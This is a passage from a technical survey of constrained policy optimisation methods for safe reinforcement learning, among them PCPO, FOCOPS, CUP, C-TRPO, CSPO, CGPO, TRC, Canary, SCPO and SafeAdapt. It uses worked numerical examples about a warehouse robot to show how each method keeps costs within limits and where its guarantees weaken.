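A line search can bring the step back inside the trust region. Yang and colleagues present PCPO's lack of a line search as an advantage, but the PCPO code in OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning methods, reuses CPO's search, according to the documentation page *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*. Shortening the step in the last row to length 1 gives (−0.19, 0.98), which still raises predicted return by 0.59 and lowers predicted cost by 1.17. The shortened step therefore compares well with CPO's recovery step.

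When there are several limits, PCPO projects the policy onto each one in turn. A later projection can undo an earlier one, as in the example with people and forklifts, so the algorithm has to repeat the cycle.

### Why the choice of distance matters

The two versions of PCPO agree when H is the identity. Suppose instead that H = diag(1, 4), so behaviour is more sensitive to the second parameter, and that the policy is exactly at its limit. The gradients are still g = (2, 1) and b = (1, −1), and δ is 0.5.

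| Method | Step x | Task gain | Approximate divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCPO, KL version | (0.29, 0.29) | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| CPO | (0.45, 0.45) | 1.34 | 0.50 |
| PCPO, L2 version | (0.55, 0.55) | 1.64 | 0.74 |

The L2 version leaves the trust region even though the policy started within its cost limit. The KL version cannot do this, because it uses the same distance for the task step and the projection. The current policy already satisfies the limit, so moving to the closest permitted policy in that distance cannot take the update further from the current policy. The bound on excess cost therefore applies only to the KL version.

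The L2 version can also stop in the wrong place. At a best permitted policy on the boundary, g points along b, so every step that raises return also raises cost. OmniSafe gives the full theorem on where PCPO stops. On the boundary, the KL version stops where this condition holds, but the L2 version stops where H⁻¹g points along b, which is a different condition unless H leaves the direction of b unchanged.

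For example, let H = diag(4, 1), b = (1, −1) and g = (4, −1), with no slack. The natural gradient H⁻¹g is (1, −1), which equals the cost gradient b. The TRPO step therefore crosses the constraint boundary at a right angle, and the L2 projection returns the policy to its starting point. Yet the step (0.1, 0.1) would raise return by 0.3 without changing the predicted cost. The KL projection gives a step in this direction.

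The KL version depends more on H, which the algorithm has to estimate. If some combinations of parameters hardly affect behaviour, H⁻¹b can be very large along them, and a small error in H can send the correction in a bad direction. Yang and colleagues found in experiments that the L2 version kept to the limits better, while the KL version improved return more steadily. They suggest choosing between the two based on the largest and smallest singular values of H, which measure how unevenly behaviour responds to the parameters.

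### Finding a better policy and fitting the network to it

TRPO, CPO and PCPO all approximate the problem around the present parameters, because solving it exactly for a neural network is too hard. Zhang, Vuong and Ross, in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, start from the observation that the problem becomes easier without the network. If the algorithm could set the probability of every action in every state separately, the best update from a policy within its limit would have the form

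π*(a | z) = π(a | z) · exp[(A(z, a) − νA_C(z, a))/μ] / Z(z).

As in CPO, ν is the weight on cost and μ controls how far the policy moves. Z(z) scales the probabilities in state z so they add up to 1. Actions with a high task advantage become more likely, unless their cost advantage cancels the gain.

In the corner example, cutting close has a task advantage of +2 and a cost advantage of +1. With μ = 4, its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73 if ν = 0, stays at 0.50 if ν = 2, and falls to 0.38 if ν = 3.

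A neural network usually cannot represent π* exactly, so FOCOPS trains the network to reduce the average KL divergence between its policy and π*. It does this with ordinary gradient steps on small batches of data, which require neither H nor the conjugate gradient method. The first step points along g − νb, the same direction as a plain Lagrangian step. As the policy moves, the divergence term begins to pull it back. FOCOPS also leaves out any sampled state where the policy has changed too much, and it stops the update when the average divergence exceeds δ.

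Calculating the weights μ and ν exactly requires Z(z) in every state, which is impractical when there are many possible actions. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose a fixed μ by trial and error and adjust ν gradually, using the same rule as Lagrangian methods.

This brings back the delay of those methods. Suppose the limit in the corner example is 2, which is the robot's present cost. The best permitted update is then no change, which requires ν = 2. If ν starts at 0, FOCOPS's target policy cuts close 73 per cent of the time and has a cost of 2.46. The cost can't exceed 3, which is 1 above the limit, so with a learning rate of 0.01, ν rises by at most 0.01 per update and needs at least 200 updates to reach 2.

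Zhang and colleagues prove that π* satisfies CPO's bound on excess cost. The proof assumes the exact weights and a starting policy within the cost limit, and it does not cover the network that imitates π*. FOCOPS removes two sources of error in CPO, the approximation around the present parameters and the approximate solution involving H, but it no longer directly checks that the next policy is predicted to satisfy the limit.

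### Projecting without linearising the cost

Yang, Ji and colleagues, in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, combine PCPO's two steps with first-order training. Their method, CUP, works as follows:

1. It improves the surrogate return, minus a penalty proportional to the square root of the average KL divergence from the old policy. This produces an intermediate policy.
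2. It looks for the policy closest to the intermediate one that satisfies

   predicted cost + β√(average KL divergence from the old policy) ≤ d.

The β term is a safety margin that grows with distance from the old policy, where the surrogate is less reliable. PCPO replaces the predicted cost with a linear approximation in the policy parameters, whereas CUP computes the surrogate directly for each candidate policy.

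CUP carries out the projection by giving the constraint a penalty weight. Gradient steps move the network towards the intermediate policy and towards lower cost, and the weight rises if the constraint is violated. This method does not need H, but it gives a true projection only if the process converges. If it stops early, the next policy may still violate the constraint.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), a common method that CUP uses to reduce noise in estimated advantages, further weakens the bound that Yang, Ji and colleagues prove. GAE has a setting between 0 and 1, and unless it is 0, the bound grows in proportion to the number of states. A robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many states, so the bound gives no information in that case.

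The bound also fails when β = 0, where it permits no excess cost. In the earlier short-cut example, the surrogate predicted a cost of 0.09 for a policy whose true cost was 0.25. With a limit of 0.09, a GAE setting of 0 and no margin, the projection would accept that policy. This is why the margin is useful, but the theorem does not specify how large it has to be.

### A trust region that narrows near the limit

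In CPO, the cost has no influence until the step would cross the limit. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, build the limit into the distance between policies. Their method, constrained trust region policy optimisation (C-TRPO), uses

D_C = D_KL + βD_φ,

where D_KL is the usual average divergence and D_φ is a barrier that depends on cost. Write k for the present slack and y for the predicted rise in cost. In the version that Milosevic and colleagues use in their experiments,

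D_φ = y − (k − y) log[k/(k − y)].

C-TRPO adds a barrier term to the distance that defines its trust region. The term is zero when cost does not change, and a given rise in cost adds more when there is less slack between the current policy's cost and the limit. A rise of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the distance when the slack is 1, and 0.031, about six times as much, when the slack is 0.2. If the rise equals or exceeds the slack, C-TRPO treats the distance as infinite, which excludes the policy from the trust region.

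C-TRPO then takes a TRPO step with the new distance. For small steps, this only requires replacing H with

H_C = H + (β/k)bbᵀ.

The extra term penalizes movement along the cost gradient but not along the boundary. C-TRPO needs about as much computation as CPO, and its only constraint is the trust region. With several costs, each adds its own barrier.

When H is the identity, the natural gradient becomes

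H_C⁻¹g = g − [β(g·b)/(k + β|b|²)]b.

The number in square brackets acts as a penalty weight on cost. In the running example with β = 1, this weight is 1/(k + 2), which rises from nearly 0 when the slack is very large to 0.5 at the limit. One-sided projection uses a weight of 0.5.

| Slack | C-TRPO step | Task gain | Predicted rise in cost | Rise with CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0.84, 0.52) | 2.20 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
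| 0.5 | (0.75, 0.65) | 2.14 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | (0.72, 0.68) | 2.13 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Almost 0 | (0.71, 0.71) | 2.12 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

When the slack is 0.5, CPO uses nearly all of it in one step, while C-TRPO uses about a fifth. An error in the estimated cost is therefore less likely to push C-TRPO's policy over its limit. The predicted loss of return is small because C-TRPO's step takes a slightly different direction that gains almost as much.

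The parameter β controls how early the barrier takes effect. Milosevic and colleagues prove that C-TRPO's update approaches CPO's as β goes to zero. This holds for the problem with the full barrier, but not for the step that uses H_C. As β goes to zero, H_C becomes H, so the algorithm proposes the TRPO step and relies on a line search to keep it within the limit. With a slack of 0.2, the search would shorten (0.894, 0.447) to at most (0.4, 0.2), for a task gain of 1.0. CPO instead changes the step's direction, for a gain of 2.2. A very large β gives a penalty weight of 0.5 at any slack, so C-TRPO never takes a step that raises predicted cost, even when the limit would allow it.

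If the estimated cost exceeds the limit, the barrier is undefined, and C-TRPO switches to recovery steps that minimise cost and ignore return. Recovery continues past the limit, and in the experiments it ended only when the cost was 20 per cent below the limit, a rule that Milosevic and colleagues call hysteresis. For the robot with a cost of 12 and a limit of 5, recovery would continue until the cost reached 4. In the running example with δ = 0.5, C-TRPO would take six recovery steps and lose 4.2 of return, compared with four steps and 2.8 for CPO.

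Milosevic and colleagues added this rule because C-TRPO could get stuck at the boundary after an unsafe start. One possible reason is that the term (β/k)bbᵀ in the matrix H_C penalises movement along b in both directions, so close to the limit it also suppresses steps that would lower cost. With almost no slack, C-TRPO would turn the task gradient (1, 2) into (1.5, 1.5) and lose the safety gain, as Uchibe and Doya's projection does. Starting again from a cost of 4 keeps the policy away from where this effect is strongest.

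The strongest guarantee applies to an idealised version that takes infinitely small steps with exact gradients. If the number of states is finite and the parameters can represent every policy smoothly enough, a policy that starts within the limit stays within it and converges to an optimal policy among those permitted. The practical algorithm estimates its slack from samples. If the robot's true cost is 5.1 but the estimate is 4.9, the algorithm takes a task step when it should take a recovery step. Milosevic and colleagues prove a bound on the true cost for finite steps, which is slightly tighter than CPO's because the barrier uses up part of δ, but they do not analyse the effect of sampling errors.

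### A stronger penalty after a violation

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, return to the Lagrangian method and try to remove its delay. Constraint-sensitive policy optimisation (CSPO) keeps the slowly changing weight ν and adds a second weight that responds immediately to a violation. When the policy exceeds its limit by c, the update direction is

x = g − (ν + αc/|b|²)b.

The extra weight is zero whenever the policy satisfies the limit. Its form comes from −cb/|b|², the shortest step that would bring predicted cost back to the limit. CSPO targets only a fraction α of the excess, since trying to remove all of it would be too aggressive with noisy gradients.

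Suppose the robot's cost reaches 12, above its limit of 5, while ν is still 0. A plain Lagrangian step would follow (2, 1) and raise the cost further. With α = 0.3, CSPO's extra weight is 1.05 and the direction is (0.95, 2.05), which improves both objectives. Setting α to 0.85 raises the extra weight to about 3 and changes the direction to (−0.98, 3.98). Belouadah and colleagues used 0.3 for navigation tasks and 0.85 for walking and running robots, where they expected larger and more sudden violations.

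CSPO divides the correction by |b|², so the correction lowers predicted cost by the same fraction of the excess however steeply cost changes. That fraction is α times the step size. With α = 0.3 and a step size of 0.1, each gradient step removes 3 per cent of the excess before the task gradient adds its own effect. An ordinary quadratic penalty would only multiply c by b, so a steep cost would produce a very large step that might overshoot.

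The correction does not always outweigh the task gradient. In the running example with ν = 0, cost falls only if the excess is above 1/α, which is 3.3 for α = 0.3 and 1.2 for α = 0.85. If the excess is smaller, cost keeps rising until ν has grown. Belouadah and colleagues prove that a small step lowers cost when the excess is above a threshold proportional to 1/α. Their threshold must also cover gradients that point in exactly opposite directions, so for α = 0.3 it would be 10.5 here. The balance also depends on the units of reward, since multiplying all rewards by 10 makes g ten times longer but leaves the correction unchanged.

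Belouadah and colleagues also propose an adaptive α, equal to the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, divided by the limit and capped at 1. This removes the need to choose α for each task, but it makes the correction very weak for small violations. For example, α is 0.1 when the cost is 5.5 and the limit is 5.

Because the extra weight vanishes at permitted policies, CSPO has the same candidate solutions as the original constrained problem. It does not guarantee that policies before convergence are safe, and it applies the extra weight only after a violation has occurred. The method needs an accurate estimate of b. If violations are rare, the estimate is noisy and dividing by its squared length can magnify the error, so in practice CSPO limits this factor and averages it over time.

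### A cost budget for every state

Chow and colleagues impose the restriction state by state. Their approach uses a Lyapunov function, an idea from control theory. Here it assigns each state z a budget L(z) for future cost. The budget in the starting state is at most d, and in every state the policy must satisfy

cost now + γ × expected budget in the next state ≤ L(z).

A policy that obeys this rule everywhere can never spend more than its budget on average, so its expected cost is at most d. The budgets must also leave room for better policies, and the ideal budgets are difficult to calculate. The simplest choice spreads the present slack evenly over time. A new policy π′ then has to satisfy

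E[A_C(z, a)] ≤ (1 − γ)(d − J_C(π)) in every state z,

where the average is over the actions of π′.

This rule avoids the main error in CPO's surrogate, the assumption that the new policy visits the same states as the old one. If the rule holds in every state, it holds in the states the new policy visits, so cost rises by at most the slack, even without a limit on the KL divergence.

In the short-cut example, with a limit of 0.09, CPO's surrogate accepts the policy that takes the short cut half the time and drives fast on half of those trips, but the Lyapunov rule rejects it. The old policy's cost of 0.01 leaves a slack of 0.08, so with two decisions per trip and no discounting, the rule allows a rise of 0.04 at each decision. Driving fast half the time on the short cut raises expected cost there by 0.4. The rule would allow a speeding probability of at most 14 per cent on the short cut, which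 gives a true cost of 0.07.

The drawback is that the updates are cautious. With γ = 0.99 and a slack of 2, the allowance in each state is only 0.02. In the corner example, the robot could raise its probability of cutting close from 50 to at most 51 per cent, even if nowhere else on its route were dangerous.

A robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many states, and so infinitely many constraints. In parameter projection, one of their two ways of handling this, Chow and colleagues replace the separate constraints with an average over sampled states. If the slack is spread evenly, the method becomes CPO without its line search, so it no longer protects individual states.

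Action projection applies a constraint in each state. The network proposes an action, and a final layer changes it as little as possible to satisfy a linear approximation of the constraint. This is one-sided projection applied to an action instead of a gradient. Suppose the old policy drives at 1 metre per second in some state, the network proposes 2, and each extra metre per second adds 0.05 to expected cost. If expected cost may rise by at most 0.02, the layer reduces the speed to 1.4. When there is only one constraint, a short formula gives the corrected action, so the network can train with the layer in place. The method can also learn from data collected by earlier policies, which CPO cannot easily do.

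The argument requires a baseline policy that meets the cost limit. If the baseline exceeds the limit, the allowance becomes negative, so the new policy would have to lower expected cost in every state, including states where it is already zero. Chow and colleagues therefore add a safeguard update that only reduces cost. They also state that their methods have no provable safety guarantee once a neural network estimates the costs. The final layer can keep an action within the estimated allowance, but if the network estimates zero cost for driving fast near people, the layer will not slow the robot down.

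### The methods compared

The last column of the table describes how much of each method's claim still holds when the method uses neural networks and sampled data. "Predicted" means that the claim holds only as far as the estimated costs and gradients are correct.

| Method | What it restricts | May cost rise within slack? | Unsafe start | Main computation | What survives approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
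| One-sided projection | Direction of the task step | No | Stops predicted cost from rising, but does not repair it under conflict | Task and cost gradients | Predicted cost does not rise |
| CPO | The whole step | Yes | Recovery steps if no permitted step exists | Products with H, line search | Predicted cost meets the limit, from a safe start |
| PCPO | The policy after a task step | Yes | One step aimed at the limit, possibly outside the trust region | Products with H | Predicted cost meets the limit to first order |
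| FOCOPS | The policy that the network imitates | Yes, and beyond it while the weight is too small | Penalty weight rises gradually | First-order gradients | A rough limit on divergence, but none on cost |
| CUP | The policy after a task step, with a margin | Yes, up to the margin | Gradient steps towards the closest permitted policy | First-order gradients | Predicted cost meets the limit only if the projection converges |
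| C-TRPO | The distance between policies | Yes, but less near the limit | Recovery until cost is well below the limit | Products with H_C, line search | Predicted cost meets the limit, from a safe start |
| CSPO | The penalty weight during a violation | Yes, and beyond it while the weight is too small | Extra weight in proportion to the excess | First-order gradients, one extra cost gradient | Cost falls for large violations if the gradients are accurate |
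| Lyapunov method with action projection | The action in each state | Yes, within each state's allowance | Safeguard updates that lower cost | Learned costs and their gradients with respect to actions | Each corrected action meets its predicted allowance to first order |

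## Why a safe direction can still produce an unsafe step

Most of the methods above control only the predicted cost. The true cost can still rise if the step is too long for the prediction to stay accurate, if the estimated safety gradient is wrong, or if the optimiser changes the direction afterwards. Even when the measured cost falls, severe harm can become more likely.

### Curvature and the length of the step

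A gradient gives the slope at one point, and the slope changes as the parameters move. Suppose the safety gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. The safety objective S = −J_C then satisfies

S(θ + ηx) ≥ S(θ) + η s·x − ½Lη²|x|²,

where η is the step size. This is the smoothness bound. The middle term is the first-order prediction, and the last term is the most that curvature can take away from it.

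When the gradients conflict, one-sided projection makes s·x zero, so only the negative term in the bound remains. In the running example, the projected direction is (1.5, 1.5), with |x|² = 4.5. If L = 1 and η = 0.1, the bound permits a safety loss of up to ½ × 0.01 × 4.5 = 0.0225 per step.

A loss of this size can occur. Suppose the expected cost is ½(θ₁² + θ₂²) and the parameters are (1, −1). The safety gradient is (−1, 1), as in the running example, and L is 1. The step (0.15, 0.15) moves the parameters to (1.15, −0.85) and raises the cost from 1 to 1.0225. Policies of equal cost lie on a circle, and a straight step along the tangent ends outside it, where the cost is higher. If the contours curved the other way, the same step would lower the cost.

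The loss is small compared with the predicted task gain of 0.45, but it can recur at every update, and 100 such losses add up to 2.25. Halving the step size cuts the possible loss per step to a quarter. Since the policy then needs about twice as many steps to travel the same distance, the total possible loss only halves.

A direction with s·x > 0 has a margin to set against curvature. By the smoothness bound, such a step improves safety whenever

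η < 2 s·x / (L|x|²).

CCPO chooses its direction from the interior of the cone, where both gradients have a positive margin. Hao and colleagues prove that when the gradients conflict without being exactly opposite, any step size below 1/(2L) improves both objectives, where L is the larger of the two objectives' smoothness constants. The proof rests on two facts about CCPO's direction, with ψ the angle between g and s:

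s·x = |g||s|² sin²ψ/(|g| + |s|) and |x| ≤ 2|g||s| sin ψ/(|g| + |s|).

Substituting them into the condition on η gives

2 s·x/(L|x|²) ≥ (|g| + |s|)/(2L|g|) > 1/(2L).

Swapping g and s gives the same result for the task. ∎

In the running example, CCPO's direction is (0.21, 1.32). With smoothness constant L = 1 and step size η = 0.1, the safety objective rises by at least 0.101 and the return by at least 0.165. The theorem allows step sizes up to 0.5, although the smoothness bound would allow up to 1.24 here.

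The result doesn't depend on the angle because sin²ψ cancels. As the gradients approach opposite directions, the margin shrinks, but CCPO's update gets shorter too. An algorithm that rescaled every update to a fixed length would lose this protection. With L = 1 and the safety gradient of the running example, a step along CCPO's direction is certain to improve safety up to a length of 1.65. If the gradients were 170 degrees apart, that limit would be 0.25.

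The theorem assumes exact gradients and a known L, and nobody knows L for a large neural network. Hao and colleagues also prove, under the further assumption that the risk gradient is small only when the risk is near its minimum, that CCPO comes close to the lowest achievable risk after finitely many updates and stays there. Their emergency-braking experiment used 1,600 updates, but their upper limit on the number needed can be about 1.3 billion. That figure assumes that the smoothness constants, largest gradient lengths and other constants of the problem are all 1, the risk tolerance is 0.1, and the algorithm's thresholds for negligible and nearly opposite gradients are 0.01 and 0.1.

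### Errors in the estimated safety gradient

Suppose the true safety gradient is (−1, 1) but the algorithm estimates it as (0, 1), because its data contain no sign that cutting past people is dangerous. The estimate's inner product with g = (2, 1) is +1, while the true gradient's is −1. The algorithm therefore finds no conflict and follows g. It predicts that safety will rise by 1 per unit of step size, but safety actually falls by 1.

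A margin protects against errors up to a certain size. If the estimated gradient is ŝ and its error has length e, then

s·x ≥ ŝ·x − e|x|.

The step is guaranteed to be safe to first order if its predicted safety gain per unit of length exceeds e. For one-sided projection under conflict, this gain is zero, so even a tiny error can make the step harmful. For CCPO's direction in the running example, the gain is 0.83, which is too small to guarantee safety under the error above, which has length 1. CCPO would also choose its direction using the wrong gradient.

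Noise in the estimated safety gradient systematically biases projection toward removing too little of the harm. Suppose we add a third parameter that affects neither objective, so that g = (2, 1, 0) and s = (−1, 1, 0), and noise changes the estimate of s to (−1, 1, 1.41). Projection then gives (1.75, 1.25, 0.35), whose true safety change is −0.5. Although the estimate was correct in both entries that matter, projection removed only half the harm, because the noise made the estimated gradient longer and the formula divides by its squared length.

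In a network with many thousands of parameters, random noise is nearly perpendicular to any particular gradient, so this example is close to the typical case. The share of the conflict that projection removes is then about

|s|²/(|s|² + |noise|²).

If the noise has the same length as the true gradient, the share is 50 per cent. Four times as much data would halve the noise and raise the share to 80 per cent.

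Rare harms need much more data to estimate. If the robot comes too close to someone on 1 per cent of its trips, a batch of 50 trips has a 61 per cent chance of containing no such event. A safety gradient calculated only from a batch with no such event would be zero.

More data may not help when the error comes from a learned critic. In the corner example, the true expected costs are 3 for cutting close and 1 for going wide. Suppose the critic was trained on few accidents and estimates the cost of cutting close at 0.5. The cost gradient at p = 0.5 then changes from +0.5 to −0.125, so the algorithm predicts that cutting close more often will make the robot safer. As long as the algorithm computes advantages from the same critic, a larger batch only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong gradient.

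Hao and colleagues connect their theorem to practice by assuming that the estimated gradients approach the true ones as the errors vanish. This assumption does not limit the error in any particular batch.

### Finite trips and undiscounted costs

A further error arises because most safety benchmarks limit the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode of fixed length, while the surrogate in CPO and many later methods estimates a discounted sum over an endless episode.

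Suppose an update removes two close passes at the start of a trip and adds five around step 150. The total number of close passes rises by 3. With γ = 0.99, however, each late pass adds only about 0.22 to the discounted cost, so that cost falls by 0.9. Following the gradient to reduce the discounted cost can therefore increase the number of close passes. Setting γ = 1 does not fix the surrogate, because its formula divides by 1 − γ.

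Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, measured this error in a simple task where the cost depended only on the agent's position along a line. For the standard surrogate, the error in the predicted change of cost was larger than the true change, so predicting no change would have been more accurate.

Their method, constrained gradient-based policy optimisation (CGPO), uses a simulator that can be differentiated. If each next state is a smooth function of the present state and action, an algorithm can follow the effect of a parameter change through the whole trip and calculate the cost gradient b of the undiscounted total. CGPO then predicts

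J_C(θ + x) ≈ J_C(θ) + b·x,

with an error of at most ½L|x|², the same curvature term as before. It solves CPO's problem with this estimate but measures the size of a step by its ordinary length. From a policy within the limit, an update of squared length at most r can exceed the limit by at most ½Lr. This bound assumes exact gradients, but it contains no factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which makes CPO's bound so loose.

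Since L is unknown, CGPO adjusts r after each update using two ratios. The first compares the actual change in return with the predicted change. The second divides the new cost's distance from its limit by the error in the cost prediction. CGPO shrinks r if either ratio is low and enlarges it if both are high. If the limit is 25, the predicted cost is 23.5 and the actual cost is 24, the second ratio is 2. But the distance is an absolute value, so an actual cost of 35 after a prediction of 34 gives a ratio of 10. A policy far above its limit can therefore pass this test more easily than one just below it. The rule affects only the next update and does not undo one that has already broken the limit.

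Dai and colleagues tested CGPO on four simulated control tasks with limits on position or speed, using five random seeds. They report how often updates violated the limit in what they call the safety-critical region.

| Task | CGPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Reacher | 14.3% | 30.7% |
| HalfCheetah | 7.3% | No figure, because CPO did not find the best permitted policy |
| Ant | 6.4% | 24.6% |

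CGPO violated the limit less often than CPO, but about one in seven of its updates on Reacher still violated it. The practical version divides each trip into short windows, differentiates through each one, and needs a critic to estimate the costs after the window ends. The critic receives the time step as an input because a robot near the end of its trip has less time left to incur costs.

The estimates were less accurate on HalfCheetah, whose simulated physics is harder to differentiate. For systems that cannot be differentiated, Dai and colleagues trained a model of the environment and computed gradients from it. This improved return on two tasks while staying within the limit, but errors in a learned model can make the gradient inaccurate, as errors in a critic can.

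### What the optimiser does to the direction

The theory assumes that the parameters move along the direction x. Many training programs instead pass x to an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each entry separately using the typical size of its past values. On the first step there are no past values, so Adam divides each entry by its own size, leaving little more than its sign.

Suppose the task gradient is (2, 4) and the safety gradient is (1, −3). They conflict, and one-sided projection gives (3, 1), which is perpendicular to the safety gradient. Adam's first step points along (1, 1), which changes safety by 1 − 3 = −2 per unit of step size. The step would have pointed the same way without projection, so the projection had no effect on it.

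A margin does not reliably prevent this. For the same two gradients, CCPO's direction is proportional to (0.76, −0.05), which improves both objectives. Adam turns it into (1, −1), which improves safety by 4 but lowers the task objective by 2, because Adam gives the tiny second entry the same magnitude as the first.

Adam also averages recent updates, as do other optimisers with momentum. Suppose the projected direction has been (1.5, 1.5) for some time and the safety gradient then changes to (−2, −0.5). The new projected direction is (−0.12, 0.47), which is perpendicular to the new safety gradient. An average that gives 90 per cent of its weight to past updates is still roughly (1.34, 1.40), because the past updates were not projected against the new safety gradient. A step in that direction lowers safety by about 3.4 per unit of step size.

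Limiting the overall length of an update is harmless because it keeps the direction, but limiting each entry separately can change the direction and make the step unsafe. For example, if no entry may exceed 1, (3, 1) becomes (1, 1).

The simplest repair is to project the optimiser's proposed step, y, instead of the gradient. In the example, y = (1, 1) becomes (1.2, 0.4), which is parallel to (3, 1) and leaves predicted safety unchanged. PCPO similarly projects after computing a step. Another option is to use a plain gradient step, for which the theory holds as written.

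### When average cost falls but severe harm becomes more likely

A policy can have a low average cost and still cause severe harm in rare cases. In *TRC*, Kim and Oh (2022) illustrate this with two policies whose total costs have the same mean but different variances.

Suppose an update lowers the robot's mean cost from 4 to 3 but raises its standard deviation from 1 to 4. If costs follow a normal distribution, the chance that a trip's cost exceeds 10 rises from about one in a billion to 4 per cent. The update still satisfies the non-worsening requirement because the mean cost has fallen.

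Kim and Oh limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst trips. For the worst fraction α of trips and normally distributed costs, it is

CVaR = μ + k_α σ,

where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and k_α is a constant, about 1.75 for the worst tenth. In the example, the CVaR rises from 5.8 to 10.0.

Kim and Oh's method, trust region conditional value at risk (TRC), learns to predict the expected cost and the expected squared cost, from which it calculates the variance. They derive an upper bound on the new policy's CVaR and, as in CPO, use a trust region to replace the part that depends on how far the policy moves. The rest of the update also follows CPO, except that a recovery step lowers the estimated CVaR instead of the expected cost. Kim and Oh report that TRC achieved 1.93 times the performance of the other methods they tested and satisfied the CVaR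 constraints in every task. The tasks included simulated navigation and tests with a Jackal, a wheeled robot made by Clearpath.

The formula can fail badly when costs are not normally distributed. The table compares a policy whose costs are normally distributed around 4 with the earlier policy, which has no close steps on nine trips in ten and 40 on the tenth.

| | Steady policy | One bad trip in ten |
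|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 12 |
| True average of the worst tenth | 5.8 | 40 |
| Average of the worst tenth by TRC's formula | 5.8 | 25 |
| Lowest limit that the Cantelli constraint accepts at 10 per cent | 7 | 40 |

With a CVaR limit of 30, TRC would accept the second policy, although its worst tenth of trips have an average cost of 40.

Tangri and Calliess avoid the assumption about the distribution. Their method, from January 2026 and now called Canary, requires the probability of a cost above the limit ℓ to be at most ε. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite mean and variance:

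P(C ≥ μ + λ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + λ²) for λ > 0,

where C here is the total cost of a trip. Setting λ = ℓ − μ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most ε gives

μ + σ√(1/ε − 1) ≤ ℓ.

For ε = 0.1 the square root is 3, so the mean must be at least three standard deviations below the limit. No tighter bound based only on the mean and variance holds for every distribution. The policy with one bad trip in ten is a worst case, where the two sides of the inequality are equal. For the steady policy, the constraint is cautious and requires a limit of at least 7, although 5.3 would be enough if costs were normally distributed. At ε = 0.01 it requires 13.9, when 6.3 would be enough, so a small ε can rule out acceptable policies.

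The constraint on probability is also incomplete, because it restricts how often trips exceed the limit but not by how much. With a limit of 5, the policy with one bad trip in ten would satisfy the constraint at ε = 0.1. Canary would still reject that policy because the bad trips increase the variance.

To use a trust region, Canary has to express the squared total cost as a sum over time steps. Without discounting, a step that adds c to a trip's accumulated cost y increases the square by c² + 2yc. A close pass adds 1 to the square if it is the first of the trip and 7 if it is the fourth. The state must therefore include the accumulated cost.

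One could estimate the probability directly by scoring each trip 1 if it exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.01 and 100 trips, the estimate would depend on about one trip. Tangri and Calliess argue that their constraint is more stable because every trip contributes to the mean and variance. They report that Canary was the only method to satisfy the constraint reliably in all three test environments. But the inequality uses the true variance, which the algorithm has to estimate, and an estimate from a batch with no disasters won't reflect the risk of them.

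### Testing each policy before accepting it

An algorithm can also check the policy that a step would produce before accepting the step. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) describes one such algorithm, SCPO. It starts from a simple backup controller known to be safe and adds a neural network whose output is initially zero, so the first policy is the backup itself.

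SCPO puts the curvature term inside the constraint. If the running example's policy is at its limit and L = 1, the step has to satisfy

b·x + ½|x|² ≤ 0.

The closest permitted step to 0.1g = (0.2, 0.1) is (0.131, 0.151), compared with (0.15, 0.15) for ordinary projection. Its predicted task gain is about 8 per cent smaller than that of ordinary projection, but under the bound it cannot reduce safety.

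SCPO does not need the safety gradient. Each update works as follows:

1. The algorithm takes an ordinary gradient step on the task and measures the safety of the resulting policy.
2. It compares this result with those of recent updates to estimate how safety changes with the parameters and how strongly it curves.
3. It finds the combination of these updates that is closest to the ordinary step and satisfies the curved constraint, with an allowance for error in the estimated slopes. The size of this problem depends on the number of stored updates and safety constraints, not on the size of the network.
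4. It tests the new policy. If the policy fails, the algorithm increases its estimate of the curvature and tries again.

If the first policy is safe and every later one passes a complete test, every accepted policy is safe. In practice the test covers a finite set of chosen scenarios, so this argument applies only to those. Cao and colleagues leave the method for choosing them to future work. The procedure also tests the safety of the uncorrected policy in step 1 and of any candidates that fail in step 4. Where a failure could hurt someone, these tests should be run in a simulator.

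The experiments are small. In one, a network learned a wavy curve while keeping its output between −1.4 and 1.4, although the curve went outside that range. SCPO followed the curve where it could and levelled off at the limits, with no violation at the 64 points it checked. These points were about 0.1 apart, so a violation between them could go unnoticed. A penalty for violations did not keep the output strictly within the range.

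In the other experiment, the network controlled the acceleration of an object with limited position and speed while learning to imitate a deliberately harmful expert. The learned policy moved towards the expert's behaviour but could still bring the object to rest from every state where the backup controller could, whereas the expert failed to do so from a substantial part of those states. Both systems were deterministic, so one run from each starting point was enough, but a warehouse with unpredictable people would need many runs per scenario.

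### Certifying a region of policies in advance

In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) certify a region of parameters before training continues. Their method, SafeAdapt, applies when a policy that is already safe on one task must learn another. It tries to find the largest box around the current parameters in which every policy remains safe on the old task. Whenever an update leaves the box, the algorithm moves each parameter back to the nearest permitted value.

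The designer first labels an action unsafe if it could lead directly to an unsafe state. A policy counts as safe if its most probable action is safe in every state where some action is not. To prove this for a whole box, SafeAdapt uses a stricter condition. In each of these states, the safe actions must have a total probability above

M/(1 + M),

where M is the largest number of safe actions in any of them. With three safe actions and one unsafe one, the safe actions need more than 75 per cent. The unsafe action then has less than 25 per cent and at least one safe action has more, so the most probable action is safe.

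SafeAdapt checks every policy in the box by passing ranges of parameter values through the network instead of single numbers. This gives a lower bound on the probability of the safe actions throughout the box. The bound holds for steps of any length that end inside the box, and it doesn't rely on a sampled safety gradient. SafeAdapt applies its correction after the optimiser's step, so the optimiser cannot undo the protection.

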